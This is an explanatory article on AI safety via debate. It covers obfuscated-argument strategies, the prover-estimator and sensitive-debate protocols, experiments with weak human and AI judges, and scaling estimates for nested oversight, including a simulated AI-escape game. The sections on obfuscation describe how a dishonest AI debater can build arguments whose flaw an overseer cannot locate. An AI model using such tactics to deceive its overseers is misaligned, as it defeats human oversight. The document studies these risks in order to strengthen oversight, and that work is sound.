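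The method can be stated exactly in formal logic. Let *F* be the false conclusion and *A* a statement that is 50% likely to be true. Alice claims "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". In logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So Alice's second claim is false if *A* is true, and her first claim is false if *A* is false. She then defends the first claim with another uncertain statement, *B*, and the second with *C*. She now has four claims, exactly one of which is false.

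| What is the case | Alice's false claim |
|---|---|
| *A* false, *B* true | If *B*, then *A* |
| *A* false, *B* false | If (if *B*, then *A*), then *A* |
| *A* true, *C* true | If *C*, then (if *A*, then *F*) |
| *A* true, *C* false | If (if *C*, then (if *A*, then *F*)), then (if *A*, then *F*) |

If *A*, *B* and *C* are independent, each of the four claims is equally likely to be the false one. Each further round doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false, so ten rounds produce 1,024 claims. Bob could find the error in the 1,024-step calculation described earlier by redoing it himself. To find the false claim here, he would have to know whether *A* is true, and Alice chose *A* because neither of them knows.

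### A number that nobody can factorise

The other example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Computers can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors.

Bob correctly says that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. He supports this with the result of a primality test and a proof that the test works. Alice says it has none. She makes two claims, that no prime factor is less than a number *X* and that none is greater than *X*, and she chooses *X* so that the debaters consider each claim about equally likely to be false.

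Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor of RSA-2048. Alice can copy his reply by saying that his proof must contain a mistake somewhere, although she can't say where.

### Why suspicion is not enough

Bob might tell the judge that Alice's kind of argument is suspect because it is long and a single mistake would ruin it. This would probably work for RSA-2048, and Barnes and Christiano don't expect that example to defeat debate in practice. Bob's proof is fairly short, and he could persuade the judge that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor. The judge could then treat Alice's failure to find a mistake as evidence for the proof, without treating Bob's failure to find a factor as evidence for her argument.

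In the physics debates, honest arguments were long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest argument trees, and each had about 30 points when it was less than half complete. At the bottom of the trees, the debaters disagreed at most about whether something was about 100% or 96% certain. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

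Bob also can't object that Alice's argument isn't how she reached her conclusion, because an expert who solves a problem by intuition has to replace the intuition with steps the judge can follow, too. Those steps may look nothing like the expert's own reasoning.

One reader suggested holding a second debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that Bob would find his reasons hard to defend. He may only have a sense, from solving many physics problems, that one approach gets messy and another stays clean. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes said that an argument about mechanics might look fishy to her because arguments from energy are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A judge who knows less than the debaters will usually have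 the same problem.

The judge could reject all long arguments of this kind, but would then also reject every true answer that needs one. Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and quote from each other's. Barnes replied that this works only if the arguments are short enough to write down. Doubly-efficient debate has the same restriction.

The result that debate can settle any PSPACE question assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters' power is limited, we can essentially trust only what the debaters can verify. In complexity theory, this corresponds to a smaller class called MA, whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a judge can check quickly using random choices.

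### Fifty plausible steps

Suppose Alice's argument has fifty steps, one of which is faulty, and Bob, her honest opponent, can do no better than guess which one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the honest opponent as guessing in this way. Bob picks a sound step 98% of the time. The judge examines that step, finds nothing wrong and rules for Alice. Bob would need 149 debates about the same argument to have a 95% chance of picking the faulty step at least once.

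A judge who assesses all fifty steps separately may not do any better. Suppose the judge finds each step 98% credible. That is the right estimate for someone who knows that one of the fifty steps is faulty but not which one, so no step stands out. But the judge can infer little about the whole argument from these estimates, because its credibility depends on how the possible faults are related.

| Relation between the steps, each 98% likely to hold | Chance that all fifty hold |
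|---|---|
| Exactly one is faulty | 0% |
| They are independent | 36% |
| They all hold or all fail together | 98% |

The rules that Barnes and Christiano used let Bob state his probability for each claim on the assumption that Alice's earlier claims are true. If he knows that exactly one of her fifty steps is false, and thinks each is equally likely to be the false one, he would give the first step a probability of 49/50, the second 48/49 and so on, down to 1/2 for the forty-ninth and 0 for the fiftieth. These probabilities correctly describe what he knows. But the fiftieth step looks plausible when the judge considers it by itself, and Bob can't explain what is wrong with it.

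Bob has the same problem when the case is laid out in Toulmin's parts, because he still has to name the faulty part. If he attacks a warrant at random, Alice supplies good backing, and the judge rules on a warrant that is in fact acceptable. The judge would probably have found every other warrant acceptable too.

The qualifiers in an argument could give the judge some warning. If the final claim depends on fifty independent warrants that each hold only "almost certainly", the judge could refuse to accept "almost certainly" for the claim itself. An honest debater with a fifty-step case would also have to weaken its claim.

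Scoring the debaters' probabilities favours the honest debater only over many debates. Suppose Alice says that a step is 99.99% likely to be true and Bob correctly says 98%. If the judge rewards whoever came closer, Alice wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead used the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two debaters gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, Alice gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, when the step is sound, and Bob gains ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, when it is faulty. Bob comes out ahead by about 0.09 on average, but all his gains come from about one debate in fifty. With a million steps, they would come from one in a million.

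### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the opponent an easier task. Bob, the "estimator", only has to state how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true. He doesn't have to find the flaw in her argument. Alice, the "prover", has to find a mistake in his probabilities, which she can't do if she doesn't know where the flaw is.

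The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers "yes" or "no" to the question, and Bob states the probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. A random draw with Bob's probability produces a "yes" or "no". Alice receives a small payment if it matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, about right or too low. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
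4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
5. A random draw picks one of these combinations, and a fixed rule determines whether the current claim would then be true. Alice is paid according to how far this result differs from Bob's earlier probability. She gains if the difference is in the direction she named and loses if it is in the other.
6. Alice chooses one sub-claim to continue with, and steps 3 to 6 repeat.
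7. In the last round, Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and a human judgement decides whether the claim is true.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Bob said a claim was 90% likely and Alice said this was too high. If his probabilities for the sub-claims imply only 60%, she gains 0.3 times the stake on average. The stake rises by a fixed factor every round and reaches 1 in the last round.

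In the fifty-step example, Bob knows that Alice's conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one step is faulty and that it is equally likely to be any of the fifty, which gives each step a 98% chance of being sound. These estimates are consistent with his first one, so Alice gains nothing for inconsistency. She has to pick a step and say whether 98% is too high or too low. If she says "too low", she gains 0.02 when the step is sound and loses 0.98 when it is faulty. Since 98% of the steps are sound, she gains nothing on average, and saying "too high" is no better.

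Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of steps because separate estimates could contradict his first answer, that the whole argument has a 0% chance of holding. If he treated the steps as independent, his numbers would imply a 36% chance. Alice could earn money from this inconsistency without knowing anything about the flaw.

The number of combinations doubles with each sub-claim and exceeds 10¹⁵ for fifty sub-claims. The proof therefore requires Alice to split each claim into only a few parts, so she would have to present a fifty-step argument over several rounds.

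Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can keep her from gaining by lying. They construct him by starting with equal probabilities and correcting every error Alice could detect, until she can no longer tell his probabilities from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces him.

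### The stability assumption

Honest provers also have to be able to win. Alice must therefore know the answers to her own sub-claims, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related, so a lower ρ means a more robust argument.

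Suppose a claim about a drug is true if most of 99 published studies are sound and support it.

| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 studies support the claim | 17 of the 66 | About 3.9 |
| 50 of the 99 studies support the claim | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| Fifty steps, all of which must hold | 1 of the 50 | 50 |

In the first row, suppose that 17 of the 66 supporting studies, picked at random, are flawed. Each study then has about a 26% chance of being flawed, and the conclusion is certain to change. Dividing the probability that the conclusion changes, which is 1, by 17/66 gives about 3.9. In the other two rows, a 2% chance of error in each part can be enough to make it certain that the conclusion is overturned.

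A Toulmin case that fails whenever any essential part fails belongs in the last row of the table. To make it more stable, Alice would need several independent lines of evidence for her claim, so that one bad warrant could not defeat it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about software. Bugs are hard to find by reading a program, but Bob can ask for tests wherever he thinks bugs are likely. Alice then needs enough tests that her case is convincing even if he doubts any one of them.

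When stability fails, an honest Alice can lose. Suppose all fifty steps are sound and the conclusion is true, but Bob answers as he did for the false argument, giving the conclusion a probability of 0 and saying that exactly one step is faulty. The human judge finally rules that the step Alice picked is true, but Bob had already given it 98%, so she gains only 0.02. If the designers had set the stakes for ρ = 4, an honest prover with a stable argument in one round of sub-claims would gain at least 1/4², or 0.0625, which is more than Alice gets.

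The rules protect the judge from false unstable arguments, but they also reject true arguments that are unstable. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, and training should teach her to prefer it, but she may not be able to find one for some true answers. Mathematical proofs are an obvious worry, since one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

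The designers could raise ρ to 50 to admit fragile arguments, but training would be much slower. They need roughly ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal, where *d* is the number of rounds. With five rounds and ρ = 4, they need about 1,000 debates. If Alice split each claim into ten parts and Bob attacked at random, they would need about 100,000.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one Irving and colleagues hoped for in 2018, which concerned a Nash equilibrium. This one concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. Alice commits first, so developers would update Bob several times for every update to Alice. If training reaches such an equilibrium, Alice answers most questions correctly but may be wrong about some, and the judge can't tell which.

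The original version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the revised version, found and corrected the error.

### A simpler protocol and a limit

These three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since designed another protocol for the same class of stable problems. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove the probabilities and payments:

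1. Alice answers the question, splits it into sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. She loses at once if these answers don't add up to her main answer.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and Alice has to defend it in the same way.
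4. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the judgement.

The sensitivity measure, fractional block sensitivity, is mathematically the same as the ρ of prover-estimator debate. Bob only has to understand how Alice's argument fits together, without knowing which sub-claims are true.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her claim, but in fact most of the 99 don't. At most 49 can support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are unsound or don't support it, and Bob has at least about a 26% chance of finding one of these if he picks from the 66 at random. If she says that 50 of 99 support it, there might be only one bad study, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. But he can still win by objecting that her argument is too sensitive, because a single bad study would remove her majority.

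In each round, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following a false claim to another false claim, so after *d* rounds he catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that minimum is only 1 in 64. But an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer after a single loss. Over 191 debates, Bob has at least a 95% chance of catching a lying Alice. If every claim rested on 99 others, checking everything at the bottom instead would take almost a million judgements.

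In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues' guarantee also holds for every question rather than on average. Both properties make the protocol better for training, but it still rejects true answers when Alice can find only fragile arguments for them.

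Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. When every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* human judgements to be right with at least 95% probability. For fifty separate steps that must all hold, that is 45 judgements, so no choice of questions can avoid checking most of the steps. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and has help from an honest Bob.

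The proof relies on the black-box assumption, so it doesn't apply to an expert who already has some idea where the fault is. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. They think opening the black box itself is implausible, because it would mean reading the "code" behind human judgement.

### How common are obfuscated arguments?

Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, but Barnes said in the interview with Filan that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" this. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and judged that someone could get good at producing them with practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the problem "emerged naturally" in this work and consider it a likely outcome of debate in some settings, a stronger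 conclusion than such informal trials can support.

The tactic was also less clearly useful when debaters wrote free text, because dishonest debaters could already be vague or change the subject. It may matter more under strict rules that prevent these easier evasions. AI debaters might also be better at it than people, who Barnes thought might not be naturally good at constructing such arguments.

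How often the problem arises probably depends on how the debaters acquired their knowledge. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident about far more questions than they could settle with an argument that a layperson can verify step by step. For example, an AI system might rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule, the system could state how well it worked on each half of the training data and invite the opponent to challenge either figure. But neither debater is likely to remember the data well enough to know which figure is wrong.

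A direct test would be to give the arguments to other experts and see whether they could find the faults. A reader asked Barnes whether the team had done this, and she said they had not done so systematically. Experimenters could tell experts that a fifty-step argument has a false conclusion and ask them to pick the faulty step. If the experts did no better than chance, which is 2%, the argument would be obfuscated in the full sense. If they were right half the time, an honest debater would catch the lie within a few debates. The papers by Brown-Cohen and colleagues and by Li and colleagues are purely theoretical and report no such experiment.

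## Experiments with judges who know less than the debaters

Even if an honest debater can find the flaw in a lie, a debate is useful only if it leads the judge to the right answer more often. To measure this, experimenters need questions that they can answer but the judge can't. Some hide a text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. Others show the judge everything the debaters see, but ask questions the judge isn't skilled enough to answer reliably. People judged many of the debates about hidden texts, but AI models judged all the debates in the second kind of experiment.

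### When the judge hasn't read the text

Most of the experiments with hidden texts use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mainly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Judges can almost never answer from general knowledge, because the stories are invented. For each question, the experimenters keep only the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

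The earliest results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for one of two answers to a question about a story. Writers had up to 500 characters, picked one to three short extracts from the story as evidence, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers who could see the whole story, but for only 90 seconds. Each judge answered some questions with the story alone, some with the extracts added, and some with both extracts and arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the extracts but no arguments.

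One possible explanation was that the two writers had worked independently, so neither pointed out the other's mistakes. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments, raised the time limit to five minutes per judgement and used only the best 16 of 32 judges. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts alone, 72.8% with arguments as well, and 72.2% after also reading the counter-arguments. The differences may be due to chance. The judges were also confidently wrong more often when they read arguments, though this stopped when the researchers rewarded them more for abstaining.

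The arguments were decent, and the researchers rated them above 7 out of 10 on average. But the comparison was demanding, because judges who saw no arguments still had the story and its most relevant extracts. The two experiments therefore tested whether arguments add anything to evidence that both sides have already selected.

Michael and colleagues then ran debates in which the judge could not read the story at all. Their 19 participants, who acted as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and software highlighted the genuine quotations. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer, decided whether to continue, and could ask the debaters questions.

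Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). In a consultancy, a single adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer. Because some questions were flawed, even a perfect judge could probably have been right only about 92.5% of the time. The debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies, and the quotations revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so judges weren't simply reading the story in pieces. The evidence is still fairly weak, because the statistical test treats every session as independent although people and stories recurred, and because the researchers added consultancy several months after the debates had begun.

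They also scored the judges, using a rule that heavily penalized confident mistakes. A judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the true answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. One who ends up 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3 before the penalty for extra rounds. The average was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy, so judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by saying 50% without listening to the adviser.

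Judges most often got a debate wrong because the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, which happened in 46% of these debates. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In consultancies, 52% of the judges' mistakes happened because they couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Better debaters should make fewer of the mistakes that lost debates, whereas a more skilled dishonest adviser would hide evidence even better.

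The same researchers found no advantage for debate over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Human judges were right in 78% of the AI debates and 80% of the AI consultancies. GPT-4 debated poorly, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers alone, as judges were right 87% of the time in those cases but only 74% of the time when it defended the right answer.

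Khan and colleagues got better arguments by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each and keeping the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds. Debaters could write up to 150 words per argument, and consultants up to 300. The human judges were 21 paid annotators who had passed training and screening, and each judged 47 questions in the final test. The table gives judge accuracy.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
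|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Without reading the story, the human judges came close to the 89% that people who could read all of it had scored on a similar set of questions in earlier tests. The AI judge fell well short of the 92.5% it reached with the full story. Asking questions during the debate didn't help the human judges, but they were more accurate when they were more confident. Counting only verdicts with at least 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

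Khan and colleagues read every case that a human judge got wrong. In debates, as with the student debaters, the usual problem was that the honest side argued weakly, mostly because it had chosen poor quotations. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge failed to get key quotations from a dishonest consultant.

Some of the rise from 60% to 88% probably comes from the quotations, since Parrish and colleagues had found that extracts help by themselves. Consultancy is a closer comparison because the judge also sees quotations. Human judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both of the later experiments.

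### Why verified quotations make judging easier

Debaters in these experiments could lie about anything except the story's wording, because software marked genuine quotations, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with Claude 2. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. The judge would have no way of knowing which story was real.

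One question used by Parrish and colleagues asks about the main concern of an alien ship in a story. The true answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the false answer is delivering them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the false answer quoted the ship saying that its masters would be displeased if the passengers were hurt, and added that the masters were "probably bounty hunters". The opponent replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship saying that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

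No quotation can prove that bounty hunters never appear in the text. But if they did appear, the dishonest debater could quote the passage, so failing to quote one counts against that debater. In the informal game with cat and dog photographs, a debater's failure to reveal a pixel counted against them in the same way.

This works because one short text contains all the evidence and both debaters have read it. An honest debater can search the story for the passage that refutes a lie, and is unlikely to meet an obfuscated argument whose flaw nobody can find. In a scientific dispute, the evidence may be spread over hundreds of papers, and a genuine quotation shows only that someone wrote the words. An AI system may also have learned something in training that it can't trace to any source. Khan and colleagues expect other fields to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental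 data for physics.

Like the classifier in the pixel game, the judges had no opinion beforehand, and the debaters' main advantage was having seen more.

### When the judge lacks the skill

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything. They used nine sets of questions. Three had an article that the judge couldn't read, five had no article and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one included images that both the judge and the debaters could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were four AI models of varying ability, with no human participants.

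The AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. How debate compared with letting the judge answer alone depended on what the judge lacked.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, no article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
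| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

On the questions with images, debate made no clear difference (p = 0.11). When there was an article, every judge, even a weak model, did best by reading it instead of a debate about it. Much of debate's advantage in the hidden-text experiments therefore probably comes from giving the judge information.

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most relevant judges in the last column, because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments. Debate helped them a little or not at all. Kenton and colleagues suggest that AI judges may be at a disadvantage because developers train models mostly to answer questions, not to assess two opposing cases. If so, training the judges might improve the results. People might also do better than these models, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

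### A critic the judge can use

By 2026, researchers had much stronger models to test. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The researchers could check the solutions automatically, so they knew when a judge was wrong.

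In this version of debate, one copy of a model proposes a solution and defends it. A second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Neither copy has to argue for something it considers false. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

The researchers measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for identifying correct solutions and for identifying wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 70%, although it has caught no mistakes. Its F1 score is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

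| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The changes of −0.2 and +1.4 could easily be due to chance. The other three are statistically significant, although the first shrank to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. In these three pairings, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because a system rewarded for wrong solutions learns to produce more of them.

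Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. The debaters were better than the judge at solving problems in all five pairings, but that wasn't enough for debate to help.

The researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem on its own. The three judges that benefited from a critic worked through the problem in at least 91% of the reviewed debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. Adding a critic seems to have made these two judges less careful.

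Both conditions held in all three successful pairings, and neither held in the two unsuccessful ones. These five pairings can't show which condition matters more, or whether a careful judge would benefit from a critic no better than itself. Human judges may also fail to meet the second condition. The argument for debate assumes that a judge recognises a fault once somebody has explained it, but a judge who treats the explanation as just another opinion may not look for the fault.

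### Debate against mediation

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that making AI systems compete is a mistake when the judge is weak. They propose a form of mediation in which two AI experts try to settle their disagreement:

1. Each expert gives an answer and an argument.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, which is the premise or step on which they really disagree.
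3. Each reconsiders its confidence, either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, or for at most five turns. The judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

In the debates, by contrast, the experts had to defend their original answers throughout. The questions came from three difficult collections: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate-level fields) and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers kept 620 cases in which the experts disagreed and exactly one of them was right. GPT-4o debated Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 debated Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

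In a third condition, called double consultancy, the judge read separate arguments from both experts, who didn't respond to each other. The table averages judge accuracy over both pairs of experts and both judges.

| Questions | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24% | 56% | 57% | 71% |
| SuperGPQA | 17% | 59% | 52% | 66% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17% | 55% | 38% | 49% |
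| All three | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

On average, debate did no better than chance. Exactly one of the two experts was always right, so a judge who picked between their answers at random would have scored 50%. Comparing debate with the judge alone, who scored much lower, is therefore misleading. On Humanity's Last Exam, debate did considerably worse than chance, and the judges did best when the experts didn't interact at all.

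Mediation has a different weakness, which is that GPT-4o-mini added almost no scrutiny of its own. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they had agreed on. The result therefore depended mainly on whether the right expert persuaded the wrong one. Before the discussion, the better expert in each pair was right in 64.6% of cases on average, so a person who knew which expert was better could have done slightly better than the mediated judges by always following that expert.

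Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that a dishonest expert would damage debate and mediation about equally, but they didn't test this. Debate is meant for situations where nobody can assume the systems are honest, and it keeps an opponent objecting throughout. In mediation, if an honest expert gives in to a dishonest one, the judge sees two systems agreeing on a falsehood.

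The experiment is still serious evidence against debate with very weak judges. When the researchers used stronger judges for the pair of GPT-4o and Claude, debate did better by about three to four percentage points. A judge apparently has to be fairly capable to learn more from an argument between experts than from their agreement.

### When debaters outgrow the judge

Debate can help people supervise more capable systems only if it keeps working as the debaters improve. Khan and colleagues tested this in a tournament of 20 AI debaters, built from four models with different methods of choosing arguments. They rated each debater with the Elo system from chess, which estimates skill from wins and losses. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the truth, and this advantage was larger for the more skilled ones. In debates between copies of the same debater, the AI judge was also more accurate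 when the debater was more skilled.

Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of questions and found a weaker pattern. The debater with the true answer again had an advantage. Stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate when an article was hidden from the judge, but made little difference when the judge could see everything. The clear improvement that Khan and colleagues found may therefore depend on the judge having to rely on the debaters for facts.

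In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) examined what happens as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. AI models played every role. The researchers gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, then plotted both against its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

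If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and the Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)). The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal and one game in 11 when it is 400 points behind.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, models judged more accurately the more capable they were, but judges did no worse when the debaters were more capable. The researchers expected the second result, because when both debaters are more skilled, their advantages cancel out. They found the same on two other sets of questions, including QuALITY, but on a fourth even the judge's capability made little difference. Very persuasive debaters didn't overwhelm the judge, which is good news, but unlike in the tournament, they didn't make the judge more accurate either.

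The study's main measure is the success rate of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger model, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the success rate is the product of the Guard's chances of winning at each step. Two steps with a 72% chance each would give a success rate of about 52%. Engels and colleagues choose the number of steps that maximizes this rate.

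When the target is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated success rates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in computer code and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system. The estimate for debate is only 1.7 points better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random in a single debate succeeds 50% of the time, and it falls towards 50% as the gap widens. Random players almost never win the other games, so the rates are not directly comparable.

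These percentages come from lines fitted to the ratings, since nobody ran the whole chain of oversight. They also depend on the assumption that if a Guard wins its game, the stronger system becomes trustworthy enough to oversee the next one, which a correct verdict in a debate doesn't establish.

### The dispute over consultancy

Whether debate looks successful often depends on what it is compared with. Sudhir and colleagues objected that consultancy handicaps the judge, who half the time hears only the argument for the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak standard for this reason. In their own results, debate clearly beat consultancy on questions where it barely improved on the judge answering alone.

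The AI judge in the experiment by Khan and colleagues was also too credulous. It believed the consultant about 90% of the time, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* by Julian Michael, who had led the earlier experiment with student debaters. Half the consultants defended a false answer, so a judge that believes 90% of them can score at most 60%, by accepting every true answer and 80% of the false ones. The AI judge's 54% in consultancy therefore reflects its credulity more than the value of an opponent. The human judges scored 78% in consultancy, so they must have been much less credulous, and their ten-point gain from debate is better evidence that an opponent helps.

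The consultant can instead choose which answer to defend, as an ordinary AI assistant would. Kenton and colleagues call this open consultancy and compare it with open debate, in which one debater chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it. On the questions with a hidden article, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 88%. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on these questions.

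When the model chose a wrong answer, judges usually followed a lone consultant but were much more likely to resist if there was an opponent. With an opponent, they also rejected right answers somewhat more often. Someone who only wants answers from a mostly reliable system may therefore do better without the opponent, while someone training the system needs to catch its mistakes. Elasky and colleagues also let the proposer choose its answer, so their three positive results don't depend on forcing a lone consultant to lie.

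Another alternative is double consultancy, in which the judge hears both sides but the two sides don't respond to each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They used an AI judge and debaters they had trained by self-play.

| Questions | One consultant | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
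| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points on both easy and hard questions. Hearing two separate consultants (double consultancy) accounted for 8.7 of those points on the easy questions and 5.3 on the hard ones. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from hearing both sides, though on hard questions the exchange between debaters may also have helped. In the mediation experiment, double consultancy beat debate by almost eight points. But on the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found that a second consultant couldn't replace the critic, because it supplied another advocate rather than an independent check. They didn't run this comparison on the grid puzzles.

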